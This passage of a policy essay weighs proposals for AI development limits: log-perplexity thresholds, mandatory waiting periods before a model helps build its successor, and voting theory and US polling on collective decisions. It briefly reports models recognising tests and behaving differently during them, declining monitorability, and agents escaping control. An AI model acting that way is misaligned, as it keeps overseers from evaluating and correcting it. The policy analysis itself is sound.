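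A rule that applies to companies still needs thresholds, such as revenue or research spending. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers that both train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test spares small firms, but it also misses a well-funded startup with nothing to sell yet. A test of research spending would catch that startup. Either test can determine which companies must send reports and admit inspectors, but not when a company should stop, because its accounts look the same just before and just after it trains a dangerous model.

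For that decision, a regulator could test for dangerous abilities directly. Amodei's June proposal would require tests for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such tests address the risks people worry about, which is a large advantage over counting the arithmetic used in training. But testers need a working model, so the results come after much of the training is done. They can also miss an ability that a clever user finds a month later.

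Tests also become less useful as models improve. In his essay for OpenAI, Pachocki notes that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely reached the top of the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Giving GPT-2 most modern tests would make little sense either. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. A threshold that depends on one set of tests therefore needs regular replacement.

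### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that companies compare their models by log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token. A company that finds a better algorithm gets a lower score from the same compute, so the score reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. According to Mowshowitz, Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, considered it a better guide than compute alone for this reason. Log-perplexity also has practical advantages over capability tests. Engineers can follow the score during training and stop the run at a chosen value. They can also forecast the final score from much smaller training runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

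Perplexity itself is the same quantity without the logarithm. If a model gives the tokens that actually occur the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of the log-perplexity, so the same log-perplexity gives different perplexities in different bases. Lambert uses base 2 in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*. Pachocki doesn't name a base in the main text of the essay, but OpenAI tracks the log of perplexity as cross-entropy loss, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Deep-learning software normally calculates that loss with natural logarithms, so the conversions below use base e, about 2.718. The last column gives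 the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 1 divided by the perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Models in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

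If OpenAI used base 2 instead, GPT-3.5 would have a perplexity of 1.99 and the last row would run from 1.62 to 1.60. Either way, the differences look small compared with the changes in what the models could do. With natural logs, the typical probability differs by only ten percentage points between the first ChatGPT and the mathematics model.

Pachocki says the mathematical results surprised him and his colleagues. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to the 0.76 model, answers to questions that some of the staff had long thought about began arriving one after another in one Slack thread. He thinks deep-learning research could see a similar rush of discoveries as soon as 2027, because researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. If AI found several such ideas about pretraining, log-perplexity could fall quickly, and he doubts that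 work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. This could happen while people were still supervising the research, so he wants a measure that works regardless of how much of the research AI does.

His figures do not show that lower log-perplexity caused the mathematical breakthroughs. Mowshowitz accepts the account of what happened but notes that most things about these models improve at the same time, so one would expect log-perplexity and mathematical ability to improve together anyway. The evidence also comes from one company's models, and each new ability first appeared only once. Pachocki treats the difficulty of predicting new abilities as a reason for care around 0.70, but nobody can show that a threshold is in the right place without knowing what lies beyond it.

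### What the score leaves out

The scores come from a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on its scores most. He warns that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Similarly, another company's new model, trained mainly on biology, might predict OpenAI's code badly and stay well above the threshold, yet still be capable enough in biology to be dangerous. A regulator who used one test text for every company would therefore also be choosing which subjects count when measuring intelligence.

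Comparisons between companies run into a second difficulty, because a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, affects the score. Suppose a file is 1,000 bytes long. Company A's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 200. Company B's tokenizer cuts it into 200 longer tokens and its model has an average loss of 1.00, which also makes 200. The two models predict the file equally well, but a limit at 0.90 would stop A and let B continue. Dividing the total by the file's length removes the difference:

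bits per byte = 200 / (1,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.29 for both companies

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte for this reason. He also gave the first comparison between two companies. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were directly comparable because Microsoft used the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use its test data, which Suleyman called a special case.

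Even OpenAI's own figures may not all be comparable. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens, so they are probably longer. That would tend to raise the loss per token and could make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord worried more generally that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. He still thinks companies should publish their figures. At first he would look at the trend within each company's models, which doesn't require a common tokenizer.

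A company near a limit would also have an unusual reason to make its model look worse, which it could do by using longer tokens, or by leaving code out of pretraining and adding it later. Any agreed test would need rules about both.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. Suppose two models predict a text of ten tokens. The first gives the right token a probability of 0.49 every time and a wrong one 0.51, so its first guess is always wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.71. The second gives the right token 0.9 nine times and 0.0001 once. Its first guess is right nine times out of ten, but the one bad prediction raises its log-perplexity to a worse 1.02. This case is extreme, and averages over long texts should usually be less misleading. The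 objection matters most when a regulator has to separate two models with nearly equal scores.

Models also cannot go below a certain floor, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. Pachocki doesn't know where that floor is. If it is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 0.06 of the removable 0.16, or 38%. If it is 0.66, the same improvement removes 60%. He expects smaller gains near the floor to bring larger jumps in intelligence, so evenly spaced thresholds would allow increasingly large jumps.

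A limit on log-perplexity alone would miss progress made after pretraining, which is its largest omission. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do, but Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't lower perplexity. A company that had reached the limit could continue with reinforcement learning, better tools and longer reasoning, so the limit would push research towards getting more from existing base models. It would also hold back a non-agentic science system that needed a better base model, even if that system was much easier to control than an agent built on an older one.

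### From a score to a limit

Pachocki asks developers to agree on how they will evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses one. They would prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and have other people try to refute them. He also wants a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no company crosses until its ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Further limits would follow.

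He doesn't set the first limit or a date for it, as PYMNTS notes. A natural choice would be 0.70, just before the range that worries him, but he does not propose it. His essay also doesn't say what the other measurements are, who would take them, or how well a new kind of monitor would have to work. An example of a milestone isn't enough, because if one company's monitor caught 95% of the harmful plans in a test and another's caught 99%, both companies could claim to have a successor, and the standard would have to say whether either was good enough. Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless called perplexity a natural metric to create limits around. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative.

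Altman and Brockman generalized the idea eight days later in the OpenAI essay that called for common standards. They proposed two principles. The first is that there should be evolving limits on superintelligence relative to people. They would apply these limits even to a perfectly aligned system, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limits could change as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold.

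The second principle is a conditional limit, and log-perplexity could supply its numbers. The first is harder to measure because it concerns the gap between AI and people, and log-perplexity measures only the AI. A person reading code doesn't assign probabilities to 200,000 possible tokens, so there is no human score to compare with 0.70. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but a person's IQ comes from comparison with other people. To apply the first principle, someone would have to compare AI and humans on actual tasks. They would also have to decide whether "people" means individuals, experts or whole organisations, since a model could far exceed any single researcher and still fall short of a large laboratory.

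For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the requirements to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This could favour some research directions. If monitorability means readable chains of thought, a system that reasons in numbers instead of words would fail however safe it was. The requirement would leave more directions open if it specified how reliably people must detect harmful behaviour and let each developer choose the method. That would also fit the essay's call for standards that suit different technical approaches. Testing whether a method meets the requirement would be difficult, though, since Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse just as models approach the threshold.

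### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposal of the same day relies less on a single score. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines American legislation with five principles:

- Risk assessment requirements: developers would have to assess and report the risks of their models, and independent auditors would check the reports.
- Testing and auditing: developers could not simply vouch for the results of their own safety tests.
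- Embedded evaluators: outside assessors would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement: a new model would have to wait before it could help develop the next.
- Pacing the frontier: developers would advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In his first essay, in September, Amodei had asked democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together.

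He wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees with both points but is less satisfied with the first two principles, because a company could write an acceptable risk report without taking the exercise seriously.

The speed limit has the most specific number. Amodei would have Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from growing out of control. In AI, the chain reaction is each model speeding up work on the next, and the wait would interrupt it long enough for people to study the newest model.

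Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it will not use a new model that advances the frontier for research aimed at improving future models until 14 days after training it. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that the company might lengthen the period, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The waiting period applies to every model that advances the frontier, unlike Anthropic's one-off postponement of its next pretraining run. The company says that it used the postponement to move staff into security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is Anthropic's own, but it gives some idea of what people can do with extra weeks.

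Safety, security and alignment research are exempt from the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. The two are often hard to separate. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its users didn't want, but also makes it a better research assistant. A law with the same exemption would need a definition of exempt research, or an outside evaluator to settle such cases.

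Lawmakers would also have to define when the waiting period starts. Training can continue for weeks after pretraining, and engineers can use the model during that time. If the wait began only when all training ended, a company could delay finishing a model and use it to develop its successor in the meantime. A safer rule would start the waiting period when pretraining ends and cover every version made from that base model. Lawmakers would also have to define when a model "advances the frontier". Otherwise a company could release a series of small updates and claim that none of them did.

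### How much a waiting period slows development

Suppose that a company needs T days to build a new model with the help of the previous one, and must then wait W days before the new model can help. The greatest number of generations in a year is

generations per year = 365 / (T + W)

The build times below are invented. One is a month and the other about four months.

| Build time (T) | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
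|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

With a 14-day wait, a company that takes four months to build each model loses only about a tenth of its generations, while one that takes a month loses about a third. With a 90-day wait, the slower company loses 43% and the faster one 75%. The wait therefore has the most effect where development is fastest, which is what Amodei wants from a control rod. Even if automation cut building time to zero, a company could complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, about six with 60 days and four with 90.

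Suppose each model halves the time needed to build the next, so the first takes 120 days, the second 60, the third 30, and so on. Without a wait, the total time approaches 240 days however many generations there are. The company could therefore build an unlimited number within a year in theory, though in practice the need to run experiments and install chips would prevent this. With a 14-day wait after each model, the company completes eight generations in the first year, counting the waits. With a 60-day wait it completes two, on days 180 and 300, and the third takes until day 390. If development did accelerate like this, Anthropic's 14 days would prevent the most extreme outcome but still leave very little time to understand each model.

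All these figures assume that no work on the successor proceeds during the wait. That overstates the effect. Engineers can continue with the previous model, prepare data, run experiments and order chips. If they work at half their usual speed during the wait, the time from one model to the next becomes

T + W/2, for as long as W is no more than 2T

With T at 120 days and a 60-day wait, the time between models is 150 days, or 2.4 generations a year instead of 2.0. With T at 30 days and the same wait, the company finishes its next model on the day the wait ends, and completes 6.1 generations a year instead of 4.1. A longer wait would not make this company produce models any less often, but it would delay each new model's use in the research.

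How much speed a company loses depends on how much it relies on its newest model, and outsiders can't easily measure that reliance. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* recounts objections to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. Sceptics pointed out that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public report, and that its spending on computing power was growing faster than its models' abilities. If most of the improvement comes from more chips, a rule about who or what does the research will slow progress less than the table suggests.

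A wait is also a greater disadvantage for a company that adopts it alone. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If build times are equal, a company with a 90-day wait would fall six months behind an unrestricted rival after two generations. With a 14-day wait, it would fall four weeks behind, which helps explain why Anthropic can try the shorter period by itself.

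Dean Ball, who wrote *Iron Makes Iron* before Amodei published his proposal, raises a different concern. He would support laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. But he thinks the fear of recursive self-improvement is turning into opposition to any use of AI to improve AI, which researchers have long done. A waiting period doesn't distinguish between levels of oversight, since it applies equally to a team that checks every suggestion from its model and to one that checks none. After the 90 days, the second team can hand all the work to its model. The rule slows full recursive self-improvement and gives people a chance to intervene, but preventing it would require another rule about what humans must do.

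A waiting period also doesn't control how far a company advances with each model. To get from a log-perplexity of 0.76 to 0.68, a company could build four models that each improve the score by 0.02, or two that each improve it by 0.04. With a 90-day wait after every model, the second plan involves 180 fewer days of waiting, but testers would have only one intermediate model to examine instead of three. A long wait could therefore encourage the large jumps that make new abilities hardest to anticipate, unless a threshold also required the company to stop for testing along the way.

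## Deciding on limits collectively

Pachocki proposed a limit based on log-perplexity, Amodei proposed one of 60 to 90 days, and MIRI's drafters proposed one of 10²⁴ FLOP, but none of them had to put their proposal to a vote. For such limits to have public authority, people with very different hopes for AI will have to choose them together. They may never agree on a direction, but groups that disagree about goals can sometimes still agree on what to rule out, depending on how they count objections and whether they vote on their rules separately.

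### Agreeing on what to exclude

Suppose a committee has equal numbers of doctors, teachers and engineers and must advise on four directions for AI research. A stands for narrow tools, B for non-agentic science systems, C for general agents, and X for AI research that runs with no human involvement. Members of each profession agree among themselves:

| Group | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
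| Doctors | A | B | C | X |
| Teachers | B | C | A | X |
| Engineers | C | A | B | X |

The doctors and engineers prefer A to B, the doctors and teachers prefer B to C, and the teachers and engineers prefer C to A. Whichever option the committee picks, two thirds of its members prefer a particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of circle in 1785. A chairperson who understands it can get any result by choosing the order of the votes. If A faces B and the winner then faces C, C wins. If B faces C first and the winner then faces A, A wins. Giving three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third doesn't help either, because A, B and C get six each.

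The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No single member always decides the result.

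Majority voting meets all three conditions, but it can produce a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) instead of a ranking. The points method always produces a ranking, sometimes with ties, but it breaks the second condition because a member can change the order of A and B by moving C in their own ranking.

Everyone on the committee ranks X last, so the members can exclude X and leave the choice among A, B and C open. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which concerns a method for ranking all the options in every possible case. To exclude X, the committee needs only the first condition. But if one member ranked X first, as a company building an automated researcher might, the committee would need a rule for overriding that member.

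A ranking also doesn't show which options people find acceptable. A diner may rank four dishes and happily eat any of them. If the doctors feel that way about AI research, a ban on X would forbid something they find acceptable, even though their ballots look the same as those of people who fear X. The committee must therefore also ask each group which directions it could accept.

Suppose each group accepts its two favourite directions and rejects the rest. The teachers reject A, the engineers reject B, the doctors reject C, and all three reject X. If one group's objection is enough to exclude a direction, all four are excluded. If two objections are required, only X is excluded. The number of objections required therefore determines whether the committee limits AI research or stops it.

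In international negotiations, a veto usually blocks a limit on research and leaves its direction open. If every country has to consent to a treaty, the likely danger is that no limit passes, even one that nearly all of them want.

### Voting on rules one at a time

Real limits come in sets, and a group that votes on each rule separately can contradict itself. Suppose the same committee considers a large training run that has already begun. The doctors want it to continue with inspectors present, the teachers want it to continue without them, and the engineers want it to stop. The engineers would insist on inspectors if the run continued, but they think there would be nothing to inspect if it stopped.

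| Group | Training continues | If training continues, inspectors enter | Inspectors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teachers | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict one another even though each group's answers are consistent. The committee has decided that training continues, that inspectors must enter if it does, and that inspectors stay out. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit named it the discursive dilemma and showed that it can affect any group that makes connected decisions. In 2002, Pettit and Christian List proved that if a procedure treats all members alike and handles every proposition in the same way, it cannot guarantee complete and consistent results for every combination of consistent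 opinions.

A committee can avoid this contradiction by giving some questions priority. Suppose it votes on whether training continues and whether any continued training must be inspected, then accepts what follows. The inspectors enter, although two thirds of the members voted against that. If it votes only on whether training continues and whether inspectors enter, it adopts the teachers' policy of training without inspectors, although two thirds wanted any continued training to be inspected. It could also vote on whole packages, but here exactly one group supports each package.

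Legislatures reduce the problem by voting on a complete bill at the end, but this is harder when different bodies write different rules. Congress might permit a kind of training on the assumption that the states will inspect it, and the states might then decide not to pay for inspectors. Each body could follow its own majority and still hardly anyone would support the combined policy. Voting on a complete bill also has a drawback, since voters who accept the whole may dislike some of its parts.

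### Agreement without shared reasons

People can also agree on a rule while disagreeing about why it is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these incompletely theorized agreements in a 1995 article of that name. For example, people may all want to protect an endangered species, some because they believe they owe something to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems or because the species might one day provide a medicine. Sunstein thought judges and citizens with deep moral differences could live together partly because they often decide particular cases without resolving the theory behind them.

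In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy. Researchers mainly concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more capable future systems often treated each other as rivals for attention. Stix and Maas argued that the two camps could keep their separate views and still work together on selected policies that served both purposes. For example, someone who studies discrimination and someone who fears losing control of AI could both want developers to report serious incidents.

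In the United States, support for controlling AI crossed party lines in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, a progressive, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right, headlined the same Washington forum on the subject, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm.

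Such agreement holds only as long as the different reasons support the same rule. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, people who had opposed it because they feared losing control would have a reason to lift the ban, but those who had opposed it because it would take their jobs would not. The coalition could split just when it had to decide whether its condition for lifting the ban was met.

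Sunstein also recognised another kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about particular cases. Support for "human control" may be an example. Eight in ten people can support it because the phrase doesn't specify how closely anyone has to supervise an AI's work. This kind of agreement is much less useful for setting limits, because an inspector needs specifics.

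### A framework from social choice theory

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to analyse collective control of AI. The paper identifies the decisions in AI development that people outside the companies could help to make. These include whether to authorise a use, which data to collect, what kind of model to build, what to train it for, and whether the finished system meets the standards for deployment.

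They describe an AI system as a function f. It receives an input X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects, and produces an outcome:

Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ)

This makes it possible to ask precise questions about the stakeholders' influence. Anonymity requires that it make no difference who holds which preference. Unanimity requires that the system not produce an outcome if everyone strictly prefers another available one. Participation requires that nobody get a worse result by stating a preference than by staying silent:

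f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) is at least as good for stakeholder i as f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ without Pᵢ)

No large AI system will always meet these standards, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often one fails. Testers could, for instance, compare its answers with and without the public's input and count how often people prefer the answers produced without it. Bachmann and colleagues want several measures because a system can pass a test of anonymity by ignoring everyone equally.

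Most of this concerns how a finished system behaves, but the framework also covers decisions about limits. At the authorisation stage, stakeholders would choose which properties to measure and what score a system must reach before anyone deploys it. To set the numbers, Bachmann and colleagues recommend procedures based on the median, the middle value when the proposals are sorted. Suppose five groups propose waiting periods of 14, 30, 60, 90 and 365 days. The mean is about 112 days and the median is 60. If the group that wants 365 days asks for 3,650 instead, the mean rises to about 769 days but the median stays at 60. The group that wants 90 days can't raise the median by exaggerating either, and naming a figure below 60 would only lower it. As long as each group prefers values closer to its own ideal, none can gain by misstating that ideal.

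The median works for one number at a time. A group might want a 90-day wait if the rule's threshold is high but only 14 days if it is low, because a low threshold would cover many harmless models. Bachmann and colleagues say choosing the measures and thresholds together, with guarantees of fairness, is an open problem. A legislature would face this problem if it tried to combine Pachocki's limit with Amodei's wait.

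For choices between kinds of model, they suggest that the public could rule out undesirable designs and leave the rest of the decision to developers. One method is the proportional veto, which the economist Hervé Moulin developed. A coalition's power to exclude options grows with its share of the members. If a coalition has t of the n votes and there are m options, it can exclude

⌈m × t/n⌉ − 1 options

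where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In the committee of doctors, teachers and engineers, each group counts as one vote, so n is 3 and m is 4. One group can exclude one option, two groups acting together can exclude two, and all three can exclude three. An option fails if some coalition could use its vetoes to leave only options that all its members like better.

X fails this test because the three groups together can exclude X and two other options, leaving only A, which they all prefer to X. C passes even though the doctors and teachers both have complaints about it. Together they can exclude only two options, and B is the only one of the remaining two that they both prefer to C. A and B pass for the same reason, so the method excludes only X and leaves three directions open.

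Applying this test to the full rankings matters because groups that each cast one veto in secret could leave X as the only direction. The doctors might strike out C, the teachers A and the engineers B, each trusting the others to strike out X. The list of options also matters, because a developer who split general agents into ten slightly different proposals would make them much harder to exclude.

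Bachmann and colleagues don't specify who the stakeholders are or how much weight each should have. They think a democratic body should settle this, perhaps a deliberative council with expert advisers. They exclude the company that controls the system from the stakeholders because it ultimately decides what f will be. So their framework can show how well a company or government has followed the public's preferences, but it doesn't give the public any power to make either of them do so.

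Anthropic tried a limited form of public input in 2023. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements on Polis, an online platform for finding points of agreement, and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers kept statements with broad support in both main opinion groups and used them to train a small model. This model performed about as well as a comparable one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias in tests.

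The participants' principles tended to describe what the chatbot should do more than what it should avoid, which is some evidence that people don't always find exclusions easier to agree on. But principles such as being fair and being easy to understand don't compete for money and computing power, as research directions do. Bachmann and colleagues object that the method of collecting the principles came with no formal guarantees, such as fair representation of minorities. The project also covered only how a model should behave once Anthropic had decided to build it.

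### What Americans tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, commissioned the polling firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 American adults online in autumn 2025. Respondents read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks", and saw examples. They also read that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. They then answered questions about the benefits and risks before giving an overall view.

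The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30% chose never, so about a third would allow it on conditions. Another 16% were content for development to proceed through normal business or as fast as possible. These results fall far short of the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement requires before its ban could end.

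The same survey shows a version of the discursive dilemma within individual respondents. They rated several approaches separately, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development while 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. A legislator who considered each answer separately could claim public support for almost any policy.

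Forced choices avoid that problem. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which does polling and research on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. It asked them to compare mandatory safety standards, a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, and no regulation. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose standards over the ban by 66% to 21%, standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and the ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%.

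These results contain no circle, because standards beat both alternatives and having no regulation loses to both. A real electorate may therefore be easier to work with than the invented committee. But the survey compared policies, and voters who agree on standards might still have circular preferences about research directions. The wording also helped standards to win. The institute described standards as preventing AI from being used to make biological weapons or from escaping human control, whereas it described no regulation as placing all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

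In September 2026, several polls followed warnings from AI researchers and reports of AI agents escaping control. Politico asked 2,064 adults about a pause, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four options for the pace of development. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator sets rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence.

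| Poll | What respondents could support | Support | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | 21% | Mandatory standards, 66% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban | 63% | No regulation, 17% |
| Politico, in Blaze Media | Pause | 48% | Continue, 31% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until someone can evaluate safety | 30% | Slow down, 47% |
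| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Pause plus ban on superintelligence | 68% | Oppose the bill, 25% |

Support for stopping in some form ranges from 21% to 68%. Some of the difference may come from events between June and September and differences between the samples. But the first two rows come from the same people in the same survey, and changing only the alternative offered changed support for the ban by 42 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute interprets the higher figure more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for prohibition, and the answers to its other questions support that. Voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was to allow them with safety rules, 47% chose to allow them and 38% to ban them.

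Where the limit is set also matters. In the institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. At least 48% must have both agreed with that and preferred standards to the temporary ban. Those answers can be consistent, because the first question concerned AI smarter than humans and the second concerned anything more powerful than today's systems. Many voters apparently want a limit somewhere beyond current models, which a poll about "a pause" can't show. The Data for Progress question has a different weakness, since its results don't show whether people supported the pause or the permanent ban.

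Other surveys found a similar mood. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults in which most worried about AI but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they thought the United States had to compete with China. Someone who wants to slow down could support either safety checkpoints or a cap on computing power. Rodriguez (2026) compares these two quite different policies for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

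There is less agreement about who should set the limits. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, the most popular choices for superhuman AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Companies came fourth, although respondents who knew least about what AI could already do put them first. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, while those in the CBS survey wanted government and companies to share responsibility. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) cites a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but had no common view of who should regulate. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) attributes this disagreement to low trust in both the federal government and technology executives.

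None of these polls had settled a decision by the November 2026 elections. Mousicos noted at the end of October that Congress had passed no federal AI law, and the Sanders and Casar bill was only a proposal when Data for Progress asked about it. Polls don't oblige anyone to act, though they may influence politicians who want to be re-elected.

### Citizens' panels and consultations

A citizens' panel brings together a small group of people, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence and discuss it before they make recommendations. A poll records what people think on the spot, often about a subject they have hardly considered. A panel should therefore suit decisions about AI limits better, because most of the public has never heard of a training threshold.

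The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience finished in November 2026. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries met for three sessions over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. AI was one of many subjects, along with political transparency, social media, education and crisis preparation. The Commission committed itself to very little, saying that the recommendations would inform its work. A panel with such a broad agenda could hardly have decided how long developers should wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

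A British exercise on AI in healthcare had a narrower subject and a clearer route to a decision. The MHRA (2026), which regulates medicines and medical devices, published evidence from public deliberative sessions, patient groups and a call for evidence that drew 760 responses. Participants wanted continued monitoring after AI tools enter use, and a balance between strict rules and quick access for patients. The chair of the commission writing the recommendations said the work would directly influence them. But Britain has no regulator for frontier AI comparable to the MHRA, which already has powers over products that need approval.

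In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed another way to involve the public. It recommended prohibiting certain uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems, with the details to be decided after a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Elected representatives would choose the subject of the prohibition, and the public would help decide what it covers. This gives the consultation a real question to answer, but it leaves the hardest work, such as defining "very powerful", to the people with the least technical knowledge. Consultations also tend to attract people and organisations with strong interests in the result, which random selection is meant to prevent.

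### The objection from speed

Public deliberation may be too slow. *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative, develops this objection at length. OpenAI's Deep Research tool drafted the report, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it. It examines responsible innovation, which asks researchers to anticipate consequences, include the public, examine their own assumptions and respond to what they learn. These practices take time and openness. If AI systems improve one another every month and companies and governments keep the results secret, a consultation may finish long after the system under discussion has been replaced.

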